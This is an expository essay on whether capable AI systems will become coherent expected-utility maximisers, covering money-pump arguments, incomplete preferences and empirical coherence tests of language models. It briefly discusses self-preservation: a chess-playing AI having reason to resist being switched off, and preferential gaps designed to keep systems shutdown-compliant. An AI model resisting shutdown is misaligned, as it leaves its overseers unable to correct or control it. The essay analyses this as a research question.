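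Grace expects a repaired agent to resemble the original. She imagines a creature that is indifferent about buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls. Someone could sell it a red ball for fifteen and buy the ball back for ten. She thinks repair is more likely to make the creature value a red ball at exactly twelve blue balls than to give it an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. But another copy might settle on fourteen, and if the price is thirteen, only that copy will buy. The difference is trivial for coloured balls, but could be serious for an AI system that gives inconsistent weight to finishing a task and to obeying its owner, because it could become coherent by prioritising either one.

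The makers of an AI system may push it towards their own preferences rather than towards coherence. Suppose a system consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays and buys one for $15, although its owner would not pay $13 on any day. The system's preferences are coherent, but the owner will still want to change them, because together the two could have done better. Her changes will make the system more coherent only if her own preferences are coherent enough.

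Grace also suspects that more coherent systems will generally pursue goals more forcefully, because they waste less effort working against themselves. For example, a company that alternates between three chief executives with different plans spends much of its effort reversing earlier decisions. She considers this hypothesis plausible but says nobody knows how strong the effect is.

### Rewarding more than results

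The case for expecting training to produce a maximiser assumes that the reward depends only on outcomes. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, points out that it can also depend on the risk an action carries. Suppose a drug cures headaches but has a 50% chance of killing the patient. Developers would normally train a medical AI system not to prescribe it by rewarding each cure and heavily penalising each death. They could instead penalise every prescription, including those that work, because the risk was unacceptable. Barrington also describes a design in which one part of the system proposes actions and another vetoes any that are too likely to break a rule.

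An expected utility maximiser would also refuse to prescribe this drug if it cared enough about the patient's life, so Barrington needs a stranger example to show that his systems break the axioms. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill, but may ignore a 1% risk of killing. He is pointing a revolver at Amber with one of its hundred chambers loaded. If chamber 1 is loaded, firing will kill her, but not firing will let many other people die. If another chamber is loaded, firing will only frighten her, and not firing will harm nobody. Ronnie fires, because the risk is small enough to ignore and he may save many lives. But if he knew that chamber 1 was loaded, his duty would forbid him to fire, and if he knew that it wasn't, he would have no reason to fire. He therefore violates the Sure Thing Principle. Training him with a reward that penalises only excessive risks would not remove this violation.

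Barrington goes too far in concluding that such systems face no pressure to become maximisers. Suppose someone charges Ronnie a penny to set the gun to fire, then tells him whether chamber 1 is loaded, and charges another penny to cancel. He has wasted two cents whichever chamber is loaded, and no duty required him to. If his reward also depends on money, training that includes such offers will teach him to refuse the first one, which he could learn without giving up his duty. So a system trained in Barrington's way would still face some pressure from outcomes, although nothing in its reward would push it to weigh killing against other losses.

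### Studying the ideal agent

Some researchers study perfectly rational agents without predicting that anyone will build one. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein argue that making very capable AI safe requires a better understanding of what a good decision is. They find that the two standard versions of decision theory do not describe an ideal procedure that real systems could usefully approximate. Faster computers will not solve this problem if nobody can say how a machine with unlimited computing power should choose.

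One of the gaps concerns what would happen if the agent acted differently. To maximise expected utility, an agent compares the results of each action open to it. But a deterministic program's code and input determine its choice. Suppose a program has to take either $5 or $10 and will in fact take the $10. The statement that it takes the $5 then contradicts a mathematical truth, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that taking the $5 would earn it $1 million. People easily imagine choices they didn't make, but it is hard to specify what the program should suppose about the action it won't take. Researchers found this problem by trying to define the ideal agent exactly, and it would remain even if every real AI system were incoherent.

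A physicist uses a frictionless slope in much the same way. It lets her work out what gravity does before she adds anything else, even though she doesn't expect to find such a slope. On a frictionless slope of 30 degrees, a block accelerates at half the rate of free fall. If the coefficient of friction is 0.05, the figure is about 46%, so the ideal is a good approximation. If the coefficient is 0.6, a block at rest stays where it is, and the frictionless model is wrong to predict that it moves at all.

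*Contra “Strong Coherence”* makes a similar complaint about AI research. It predicts that most safety work on strongly coherent agents will not apply to powerful real systems, because those systems will be of an importantly different type. Whether the work applies depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw from it. The chess robot has a reason to resist being switched off as long as it usually acts to win more games and understands that it can't win any while it is off. A few circular preferences about openings would not change that. But a researcher who studies only maximisers that weigh breaking a rule against the benefits may conclude that any AI system will break a rule if the benefit is large enough. That is false of Barrington's system with a veto, which the researcher's model excludes from the start.

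## Which axioms the threat of exploitation supports

The forecast that advanced AI will maximise expected utility depends on all the axioms, because the representation theorem fails if any is missing. The trader with the apple, pear and quince can exploit only agents with circular preferences, and people can violate independence or completeness without having such preferences. Gustafsson (2022) argues in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* that the threat of exploitation supports all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, though he admits that his argument for continuity falls slightly short of a money pump. Elliott Thornley thinks the argument for completeness fails.

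### Buying back a sure million

Allais's answers are easy to exploit when the prize depends on one ticket drawn from a hundred. The agent starts with gamble C, which pays 1 million on tickets 1 to 11. She prefers gamble D, which pays 5 million on tickets 2 to 11, so she pays a trader $100 to swap. Someone then draws the ticket and announces only whether its number is between 1 and 11.

If it isn't, she gets nothing, as she would have with C, and is $100 poorer. If it is, she has ten chances in eleven of 5 million and one chance in eleven of nothing. The trader offers to swap this gamble for a certain million if she pays another $100. She accepts because she likes certainty. She ends up with the million that C would have paid her, minus $200. She would have done better to keep C, whichever ticket comes up.

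This assumes that she prefers the sure million to a ten-in-eleven chance of 5 million, which her Allais answers don't imply. The cautious agent used earlier to illustrate Buchak's theory has the opposite preference. The trader can exploit that agent by starting her with B, which pays 5 million on tickets 2 to 11 and 1 million on tickets 12 to 100. She pays $100 to swap B for A, a certain million. If the ticket is one of the first eleven, she pays another $100 to swap the million for a ten-in-eleven chance of 5 million, which is what B would have given her. So whichever of these two options she prefers, one of her two Allais answers can cost her money.

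*Money pumping* gives a short proof that independence protects an agent from sure losses of this kind. Suppose a draw will turn the agent's gamble into either X or Y, and the trader's into either X′ or Y′. If the agent satisfies independence and prefers the trader's gamble, she must prefer X′ to X or Y′ to Y. So at least one result of the draw leaves her better off for having traded.

### Three ways of planning ahead

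How much the agent loses depends on how she plans. A *naive* chooser picks the plan she likes best of all those open to her and starts on it, without asking whether she will stick to it. In the pump that starts from C, her favourite plan is to buy D and keep it. She pays the first fee, makes a new plan when she hears about the ticket, and pays the second.

A *sophisticated* chooser works backwards from the last offer. She foresees that if she bought D, she would exchange it for the million and end up with C minus the fees. So she keeps C and loses nothing. But she would rather have D, and can't get it because she can't trust herself to turn down the million.

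A trader can exploit this weakness. In a pump from *Money-Pump Arguments*, applied here to Allais's gambles, she already holds D. The trader says that if the ticket is one of the first eleven, he will offer to swap her gamble for the sure million, free. She knows she would accept, which would turn her D into C. He will promise not to make that offer if she pays him $100 now. She prefers D minus $100 to C, so she pays. If she had refused both offers, she would have kept D and been $100 better off whichever ticket was drawn.

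A *resolute* chooser keeps to her plan, as McClennen recommended. She refuses to pay the $100, learns that the ticket is one of the first eleven, and turns down the million. She avoids the money pump, but she gets nothing if the ticket is number 1.

### A coin toss between Allais's two problems

Gustafsson describes another money pump that works regardless of how the agent feels about the first eleven tickets. The trader will toss a coin and give her C if it lands heads and B if it lands tails. These are the options she rejects in Allais's two problems, so after the toss she will pay, say, $20 to swap C for D, or B for A.

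| | 5 million | 1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads C, tails B | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| Heads D, tails A | 5% | 50% | 45% |

The swap costs her $20 and leaves her overall chances as they were before the toss. If she foresees this, she will pay $10 in advance to have the swaps withdrawn. She has then paid $10 for chances she could have had for free by turning the swaps down. The argument requires her to prefer losing $10 to losing $20 when her chances are otherwise the same, which even a very cautious person can accept.

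The same device works on a second example of Ellsberg's, in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Suppose an agent with these preferences gets a bet on "red or yellow" if a fair coin lands heads and a bet on black if it lands tails. Before the toss, she has an even chance of winning whatever colour is drawn. After the toss, she will pay to exchange "red or yellow" for "black or yellow", or black for red. A plan to make those swaps also gives her an even chance before the toss, whatever colour is drawn.

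### Risks that did not come up

McClennen defends the resolute chooser on practical grounds. The resolute chooser keeps D for nothing, while the sophisticated chooser pays $100 for it, and both would rather not pay. It would be odd if rationality required the way of choosing that leaves an agent with less of what she wants.

The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that an agent who breaks independence should not judge what remains of a gamble as if the rest had never existed. His example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. She tosses, and Abigail wins. Benjamin then argues that his mother should toss again, because she prefers a coin toss to giving Abigail the treat. She can reply that he has had his chance. The risk that Abigail ran is over, but it still affects what their mother should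 do. Similarly, on Machina's view, the 89 tickets that would have paid nothing can still matter to someone holding D after she learns that none of them was drawn.

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond defended the opposite principle, that an agent should treat what remains of a decision as she would treat a new decision with the same options. He showed that if she does this at each stage and cares only about consequences, her choices obey independence. Gustafsson relies on a similar principle, Decision-Tree Separability, under which the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach.

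Gustafsson examines several ways of being resolute and finds none of them a good answer to the money pumps against independence. The agent might choose against her preference, but that is irrational if her preferences already cover everything she cares about. If she instead changes her preferences when she adopts a plan, she avoids the pump by giving up the preferences she was trying to defend. She might bind herself to refuse the million, but that is an extra option, and the trader can make it expensive. Finally, she might care about keeping to her plan for its own sake. He replies that having made a plan is no reason to follow it once the reasons for making it are gone.

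Machina's example of the mother supports resolute choice less than it first appears to. Tossing again would be unfair to Abigail, so by Broome's rule the mother can treat "Benjamin gets the treat after losing a fair toss" as a different and worse outcome. She can then satisfy the axioms. Someone holding D has no comparable reason to refuse the million, because taking it would not be unfair to anyone.

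But Gustafsson's principle is also unlikely to persuade someone who rejects independence. Independence requires her to ignore tickets 12 to 100 before the draw because C and D pay the same on them. Decision-Tree Separability requires her to ignore the same tickets after the draw because none of them came up. If she thought they mattered before the draw, she can think they still matter afterwards. The pump is therefore a good argument against rejecting independence while accepting Gustafsson's principle, since anyone who does so pays for what she already has. Someone who rejects both can avoid the fee, provided that she will actually turn down the million.

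### How much of independence the pumps support

The pumps directly support only a weak form of independence, which says that mixing in a third option never reverses a preference. Expected utility theory requires the preference to remain after the mixing. Suppose someone judges every gamble by its worst possible prize. She prefers $2 to $1, but she is indifferent between an even chance of $2 and an even chance of $1, because either may leave her with nothing. The pumps can't exploit her, because her preference disappears but doesn't reverse. Gustafsson, in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, stresses that versions of independence differ in how far they support expected utility theory and in what assumptions their defence requires.

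To rule out her preferences, *Money-Pump Arguments* adds the assumption that making one prize in a gamble slightly worse makes the whole gamble worse. This is hard to deny, but the argument also assumes transitivity and completeness. For example, if mixing in the third option turned the preference into a preferential gap, only completeness would rule that out. Much of the case for independence therefore depends on whether the threat of exploitation supports completeness.

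### From Lisbon to Oslo and back

Suppose someone is considering three job offers: A is a job in Lisbon, A+ is the same job with a $500 bonus, and B is a job in Oslo. She prefers A+ to A, but she can't rank Lisbon against Oslo, and adding or subtracting $500 doesn't change that. She therefore has a preferential gap between B and each of the Lisbon offers. If she were indifferent between A and B, she would prefer A+ to B.

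No utility function fits these preferences. If having no preference meant equal utility, B would have the same utility as both A and A+. A and A+ would then have equal utility, but she prefers A+. John Wentworth and David Lorell make this point in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) with a diner who prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them.

A recruiter offers to swap A+ for B. She doesn't prefer A+ to B, so her preferences permit the swap. He then offers to swap B for A, which her preferences also permit. If she accepts both, she ends up with the Lisbon job without the bonus, which she likes less than what she started with.

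Her preferences don't require her to accept either swap, though. If she decides on each offer by tossing a coin, she will lose the bonus only a quarter of the time. The recruiter may succeed only in exchanging one job for the other. Gustafsson calls pumps like this non-forcing and agrees that they are implausible ways to take someone's money.

Rabinowicz suggests a model, described in a footnote in *Money-Pump Arguments*, that helps explain what goes wrong. In it, she is undecided between two complete rankings. One puts Oslo above both Lisbon offers, so it favours the first swap. The other puts Oslo below both, so it favours the second. But both rankings put A+ above A, so neither favours making both swaps.

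### Refusing anything worse than what she gave up

Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse, by the agent's own preferences, than one the agent has already turned down. The job-seeker can still exchange A+ for B, but she will then refuse A, because she has already turned down A+, which she prefers to A. Refusing doesn't go against her preferences, since she doesn't prefer A to B.

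Thornley shows that the policy will never force her to choose against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance what offers are coming, and she plans ahead. Suppose she turns down X and then has to choose between Y and Z. At least one of them is not worse than X, because otherwise she would have foreseen this and kept X. Say it is Z. The policy could force her to take Z against her preference only if she preferred Y to Z and Y was worse than X. But then, by transitivity, Z would be worse than X too, which contradicts the assumption that it is not.

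Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned this idea into a general rule for choosing plans, where a plan specifies what the agent will do at every point she might reach. At each stage, the agent sets aside any available plan that is worse than another, along with any plan she finds exactly as good as one already set aside. This step comes from Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Petersen adds that the agent must also avoid any remaining plan that was worse than another at an earlier stage. She may then pick freely from the rest.

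For the job-seeker, the plan of making both swaps is unacceptable from the start because keeping A+ is better. When she holds B and the recruiter offers A, the two jobs look equally acceptable in isolation, but Petersen's addition still excludes A. He proves that, in general, any plan acceptable at the start remains acceptable as the agent carries it out, and a plan unacceptable at the start never becomes acceptable later. The agent therefore never follows a dominated plan.

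The result holds for naive choosers when they know what each choice will lead to. It also holds for them under uncertainty if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what they plan to do after it. For sophisticated choosers, the result doesn't require that restriction, but it does require Petersen's addition, because he shows that Bradley's rule alone can leave them with a dominated plan. The result follows immediately for resolute choosers, since they never carry out a plan they found inferior at the start.

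### Thornley's verdict on the theorems

Petersen's agent avoids dominated strategies, yet no utility function represents its preferences. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. AI researchers had often presented this claim as a theorem, but Thornley had already checked the results they cited and found no such theorem among them.

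The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage aren't about dominated strategies, and de Finetti's theorem restricts an agent's probabilities but not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. For these agents, a policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances. Money-pump arguments don't establish that preferences must be complete and transitive, because they rest on assumptions about rational choice that an agent, or a philosopher, can reject.

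Some critics reply that a trader could in effect complete the agent's preferences by swapping goods it can't compare in whatever direction suits him. The policy blocks this, as it blocked the recruiter. These critics also object that a rock avoids dominated strategies too, because it has no preferences, so avoiding them is no reason to expect incomplete preferences in powerful machines. This is unfair to Thornley's example, because the job-seeker has preferences and acts on them. The proof doesn't limit how capable she is or how many gaps her preferences have.

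### Four job offers

Gustafsson accepts that the two swaps alone don't make a convincing pump, and offers a longer one. The job-seeker holds the Lisbon job with the $500 bonus. The recruiter will make up to four offers, and will stop as soon as she accepts one:

- Lisbon with a $400 bonus;
- Lisbon with a $300 bonus;
- Oslo with a $500 bonus;
- Oslo with a $400 bonus.

She knows all this in advance, and none of the bonuses is large enough to settle the choice between the cities.

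At the final offer, she might keep Lisbon with $500 or take Oslo with $400. So if she refuses Oslo with $500, she risks ending up with Oslo with $400, and she can't get anything she prefers to what she refused. Gustafsson argues that rational caution requires her to accept Oslo with $500.

When the recruiter offers Lisbon with $300, she therefore foresees that refusing will get her Oslo with $500. She has no preference between the two, so she might accept. That makes it risky to refuse Lisbon with $400 at the start, because she could end up with Lisbon with $300, and again nothing that might follow is preferable to what she would be refusing. To be cautious, she must accept Lisbon with $400, although she could have kept Oslo with the full $500 by refusing every offer.

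Thornley's policy breaks this chain. After refusing Lisbon with $400, the job-seeker won't take Lisbon with $300. If she then refuses Oslo with $500, the policy also rules out Oslo with $400. She keeps a $500 bonus whichever city she chooses.

Gustafsson objects that an offer an agent can no longer accept is a sunk cost. Suppose two people hold the Oslo job and each get an offer of the Lisbon job without a bonus. Only one of them gave up the Lisbon job with a bonus to get the Oslo job. Thornley's policy forbids only that person to accept, although both have the same preferences and options. Gustafsson also considers an agent who keeps to a plan unless she prefers to depart from it. He grants that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required agents to keep to plans in this way, but he denies that it does.

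Thornley is asking what a capable machine will do, so he needs only that a machine can follow the policy without ever acting against its preferences, not that rationality requires the policy. Someone could agree with Gustafsson that past refusals give an agent no reason to do anything, and still expect a machine with preferential gaps to take them into account because doing so avoids losses and has no downside. Gustafsson's argument is therefore much stronger as a claim about ideal rationality than as support for the forecast about AI.

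### The need for memory

The policy requires the agent to remember what it has turned down. An agent with no memory could still be sure to avoid the double swap by deciding in advance how it will settle each comparison. It could always take Oslo, always take Lisbon, or take Oslo over A but not over A+. Each of these rules amounts to a complete ranking of the three jobs.

A single program can easily keep a record of past offers, but this is harder for many copies that spend from the same account without sharing their records. A trader could get one copy to exchange A+ for B and another to exchange B for A without either copy breaking the policy.

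### Pay and holiday

Even with perfect memory, an agent that follows the policy may behave as if its preferences were complete. Suppose an employee can't weigh pay against holiday, so she prefers one contract to another only if it is better in one respect and no worse in the other. Today her employer offers her $10,000 more pay for one less day of holiday. She knows that tomorrow he will offer ten more days of holiday for $1,000 less pay.

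Her preferences permit her to refuse either offer on its own. But if she refuses both, she keeps her old contract, when accepting both would have given her $9,000 and nine days more. So if she refuses today's offer, the policy requires her to accept tomorrow's, even though she has a preferential gap between the two contracts then available.

She may accept both offers, only today's or only tomorrow's. Each of these choices would also suit somebody with a fixed exchange rate between money and time:

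- someone who values a day of holiday at less than $100 would accept only the extra pay;
- someone who values it at more than $10,000 would accept only the extra holiday;
- someone in between would accept both.

No exchange rate justifies refusing both. When the employee follows the policy, an observer could not tell her apart from someone who knows exactly what a day off is worth.

Petersen calls this worry trammelling. He replies that an agent can follow one of several acceptable plans without preferring it. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict that it will eat, but it could equally well have gone to the water. Wentworth replies that this moves all the trammelling to the first moment. If the agent picks a plan then and afterwards acts as if its preferences were complete, it doesn't help that other plans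 were once acceptable. This objection matters most to people who want to build preferential gaps into AI systems to make them easier to shut down, because they need the gaps to keep affecting what the system does.

Petersen also proved a limit on trammelling that applies even when the agent meets options it had never thought of. Suppose the options fall into groups, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. Then the agent can still choose the best option from any group, however many decisions it faces. The Lisbon and Oslo offers form such groups as long as the bonuses are small. The critics have the better case about gaps like the employee's, because her contracts don't form such groups. A contract that is excellent in both respects can be compared with two others that can't be compared with each other.

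### What is left without completeness

Without completeness, the threat of exploitation no longer supports all of transitivity. Someone may prefer A to B and B to C but have a preferential gap between A and C, meaning they neither prefer one to the other nor are indifferent. This violates transitivity, but the preferences don't form a cycle that could be exploited, and Gustafsson needs completeness to rule them out. He doesn't need completeness to argue against cycles that contain at least one strict preference, even if every other step is indifference. Petersen's proofs assume only that preferences contain no such cycles, and Bradley holds that rationality requires no more consistency than this.

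The case for continuity is weaker, because the agent Bales described, who pays a penny to avoid even the tiniest risk, gets a slightly smaller risk for her money. Gustafsson thinks it is still irrational to accept trades that come arbitrarily close to pure exploitation, but he admits this principle may be less compelling than one against accepting sure losses.

| Axiom | Pump | Extra assumption | Escape |
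|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity (circles only) | Paying a cent to keep an apple | Earlier plans don't bind her | Keep to a plan, if she can find an outcome worth choosing |
| Independence | Paying $100 to keep D | Tickets that didn't come up no longer matter | Decide before the draw to refuse the million, and refuse it |
| Completeness | Four job offers | Offers she has refused no longer matter | Refuse anything worse than what she has turned down |
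| Continuity | Paying a penny to avoid a tiny risk | An almost certain loss counts as exploitation | Insist that the smaller risk is worth a penny |

Little about cyclic preferences remains unsettled, since few people defend them and the escape from exploitation may not be available. A money pump that guaranteed a loss would settle the argument over continuity, but Gustafsson looked for one and didn't find it.

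The dispute over independence would depend on whether there is a convincing case in which a risk that didn't materialize still matters, and in which unfairness, disappointment or some other difference between the outcomes can't explain why. Machina's example of the mother doesn't meet that test. To win over the other side, Gustafsson would need an argument for ignoring such risks that appeals to people who don't already accept independence.

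In the case of completeness, a theorem about preferences like the employee's, where Petersen's groups don't exist, could show how much freedom the policy leaves. It would not show whether real AI systems will learn the policy or learn to rank everything. Researchers could test that by training systems on sequences of swaps, giving some a record of earlier offers and others none. If a small bonus settled choices after training that it hadn't settled before, the gaps in the systems' preferences would have closed.

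## Whether AI systems become more coherent as they become more capable

Omohundro and Yudkowsky expected optimisation to remove a machine's inconsistencies. Developers have been optimising language models for years, so if this effect is strong, newer and larger models should break the axioms less often than older and smaller ones. Researchers who have tested this disagree, partly because they use "incoherent" for different faults.

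Suppose a charity asks a language model which projects to fund.

- The model violates an axiom if it prefers a clinic to a school, a school to a well and a well to a clinic, or if it gives a probability of 0.6 both to a drought next year and to no drought.
- Its preferences fail to extend to strengthened options if it prefers a clinic with ten beds to the school, but prefers the school to a clinic with twenty.
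- Its errors are random if it recommends a different bad project each time the charity asks the same question.

To a decision theorist, a model is incoherent only if its preferences violate an axiom. Suppose a model prefers a ten-bed clinic to a school, but prefers the school to a twenty-bed clinic. If it also prefers twenty beds to ten, its preferences form a cycle, which violates an axiom. Researchers who test for preferences that fail to extend in this way also count much smaller lapses. A model can choose at random between a clinic and a school it finds equally good without violating any axiom. If it repeats the same cycle every time, it is incoherent even though its choices aren't random.

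### Fitting utilities to 500 outcomes

The best-known evidence that coherence grows with capability comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). They compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

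Since models don't always give the same answer, Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities instead of a single number. The model is supposed to draw a utility from each curve and choose the outcome with the higher draw. If outcome x has mean utility μₓ and variance σₓ², and likewise for y, then

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or 84% of the time. A program searches for the means and variances that best match the recorded choices, and the researchers then check how well these predict comparisons left out of the search. If a model's choices were full of circles, no set of means would predict them well.

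Mazeika and colleagues measured models' capability by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The predictions were more accurate for more capable models. Circular preferences among three randomly sampled outcomes also became rarer, falling below 1% of trios for the largest models. Choosing by coin toss would produce them in a quarter of trios.

The expected utility test used lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices, as they had for ordinary outcomes, and compared it with the average utility of the prizes. If getting nothing has a utility of 0 and getting $100 has a utility of 1, the lottery should have a utility of 0.5, so a fitted utility of 0.7 would be an error of 0.2. The average error was smaller in more capable models, both when the odds were stated and when the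 models had to judge them, for instance when comparing "a Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" with victories by individual candidates.

This test is stricter than the axioms in one respect. The fitted numbers depend on how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities come from choices between lotteries. The two scales could differ even for a perfectly coherent agent, so a large error doesn't prove a violation of the axioms, but a small error is good evidence that the model ranks those lotteries by something close to an average.

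Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models answered more decisively, which they interpreted as a sign of completeness. But a model that is only allowed to answer "A" or "B" cannot report a preferential gap. Either a gap or indifference could produce an even split between the two answers. Slightly improving one outcome, as with the bonus on the Lisbon job, would distinguish the two.

A model that ignores the question can also produce an even split. If a small model always answers "A", each outcome wins half the time when the options are shown in both orders, and preferences sampled from those splits will form circles about as often as coin tosses do. Circles may therefore become rarer in larger models partly because those models read the options properly. The fitted utilities also predicted models' free answers imperfectly. When asked which painting they would save from a museum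 fire, for example, the largest models named the one with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time.

### Rankings that exist only on average

Averaging a model's answers over both orders of presentation can create a ranking that the separate answers don't contain. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short stories in which somebody violates a moral principle, such as loyalty or fairness, and asked which violation was worse. The seven principles made 21 pairs per set, and each model answered twelve sets, one for each combination of six severity levels and two orders of presentation. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output instead of sampling answers, and they didn't let the model reason first.

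In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the principles agreed with the more probable answer to every pair. Choosing answers by coin toss would produce such a ranking in only about one set in 400. But the model gave at least 90% probability to every answer the ranking required in only 8 sets. Wasson and colleagues also found that reversing the order of the two stories changed the ranking or the violations of transitivity in 26 of 30 cases.

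They then averaged each model's probabilities over all twelve sets. The averages gave a consistent ranking for four of the five models, and the four rankings were nearly the same. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. The table shows how this can happen, using a made-up case with three violations, A, B and C. It gives the probability that the model calls the first violation in each pair worse.

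| | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Reversed order | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

In the original order, the model usually says that A is worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. In the reversed order, it says the opposite about each pair, which is also a cycle. Averaging the two orders ranks A first, B second and C third, although the model never gave answers that fit this ranking.

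Averaging is reasonable if a model has a stable ranking and a habit of favouring whichever option comes first, because the habit then cancels out. Buchanan and Foster (2026) used it this way in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, where they asked twelve models to choose between investments described by an expected return and a measure of risk. Given two identical investments, most of the models chose almost entirely by position. After averaging, eleven of the twelve scored above 0.95 out of 1 for transitivity, and none of them failed the test of rejecting an investment that was worse on both counts.

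Perhaps these results look so much better than the moral rankings because each investment consists of two numbers, and a simple formula can rank all the investments. Even so, adding a third, clearly inferior investment often changed the odds of a model choosing one of the first two over the other. This breaks a rule called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is distinct from the independence axiom. In three pairs of related models, the larger one followed the irrelevant-alternatives rule less closely. Scores fell from 0.644 to 0.322 between the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3, from 0.920 to 0.763 between the smaller and larger Llama 3.1, and from 0.586 to 0.301 between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o.

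Someone looking for the values behind a model's answers has good reason to average over the order in which options are listed, because this removes the model's tendency to favor a particular position. But a trader dealing with the model decides which option to list first. If the model's choices change with the order, he may be able to exploit it even though its average preferences are perfectly transitive.

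### Seven versions of one outcome

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices shows little unless the preferences extend to new cases. They took outcomes from the list of 500 and turned each into a "ladder" of seven versions, with three weaker versions below the original and three stronger ones above it. A ladder about an endangered species might run from a slight slowing of its decline to a full recovery. They used one AI model to write the ladders, had people review them, then used another model to check them, and kept 100.

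The model then compared each version with 30 fixed outcomes from outside its ladder, twenty times each. This gives a curve of seven winning rates for each pairing of a ladder with an outside outcome, or 3,000 curves per model. If the model's preferences extend properly, no curve should fall as the versions move up the ladder. Across 16 versions and settings of the models, an average of 59.5% of curves met this condition.

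The models could order the versions within a ladder. When they chose between two versions from the same ladder, they picked the stronger one 97% of the time on average. So a model could prefer the fifth version to the fourth when it saw them together, yet choose the fifth less often than the fourth when each was paired with an outcome from outside the ladder.

| Share of curves that never fall | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
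|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Size did not predict the result. GPT-5.4 did worse than its Mini version whether or not the models reasoned first, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning helped at every size of GPT-5.4 but made GLM-4.5 Hybrid worse. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that Mini may owe its score to distillation, which trains small models on the output of larger ones.

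The 59.5% looks much worse than the finding that fewer than 1% of trios form circles, partly because the ladder test is far stricter. One changed answer in twenty can make a curve fail. If each of the six steps had an independent 92% chance of not falling, only 61% of curves would pass. Trios drawn at random from 500 varied outcomes also contain few close calls, whereas neighbouring versions on a ladder are alike by design, so a model could easily do well on one test and badly on the other.

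The measure also has the opposite weakness, because a completely flat curve passes. A flat curve can be reasonable, since even the weakest version of a medical breakthrough is better than a pet parrot, but it provides no evidence that the model's preferences respond to improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score but also the smallest share of curves with a statistically significant trend, 58%. Reasoning lowered that share at all three sizes of GPT-5.4, for example from 82% to 70% for Mini. Part of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from curves that became flat.

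The results also varied by subject. With reasoning, models kept 89% of curves in order on ladders about life and species, but only 39% on ladders about personal freedom. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's figure from 56% to 90% for life and species, but only from 7% to 10% for religion. Ajayi and colleagues think the models may be reproducing real disagreements in the text they learned from. If so, a larger model trained on the same text could reproduce those disagreements more faithfully.

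Tak and colleagues directly tested models of several families and sizes on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, and also found that the models complied more when reasoning was switched on. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose between sure sums and gambles almost exactly by expected value. It remained very averse to bets with unknown odds, as people are with Ellsberg's urn. This aversion breaks the laws of probability only if the model avoids the unknown odds whichever colour wins. Steering the models towards an emotion such as fear, through the prompt or by altering their internal activity, modestly reduced their compliance with the axioms, and stronger steering reduced it more.

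### Betting against a model's forecasts

De Finetti's theorem lets researchers test probabilities without waiting to see what happens. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) showed 15 models a stock's returns over the past 60 days and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability that the return would fall within each of the 14 combinations of one, two or three ranges. They asked each question in a separate session. A program then found the bets with the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked, the measure of sure loss used earlier for the rain tickets.

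In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall in the range just below zero, 0.3833 that it would fall in the range just above, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either range. The first two add up to 0.7833. At prices set by these probabilities, a trader can buy a ticket on each of the two ranges for a total of 26.11 cents and sell a ticket on the combined range for 27.22 cents, with a prize of a third of a dollar on each ticket. If he owes a prize, he also collects one, so he keeps 1.11 cents for every dollar of prizes whatever the stock does.

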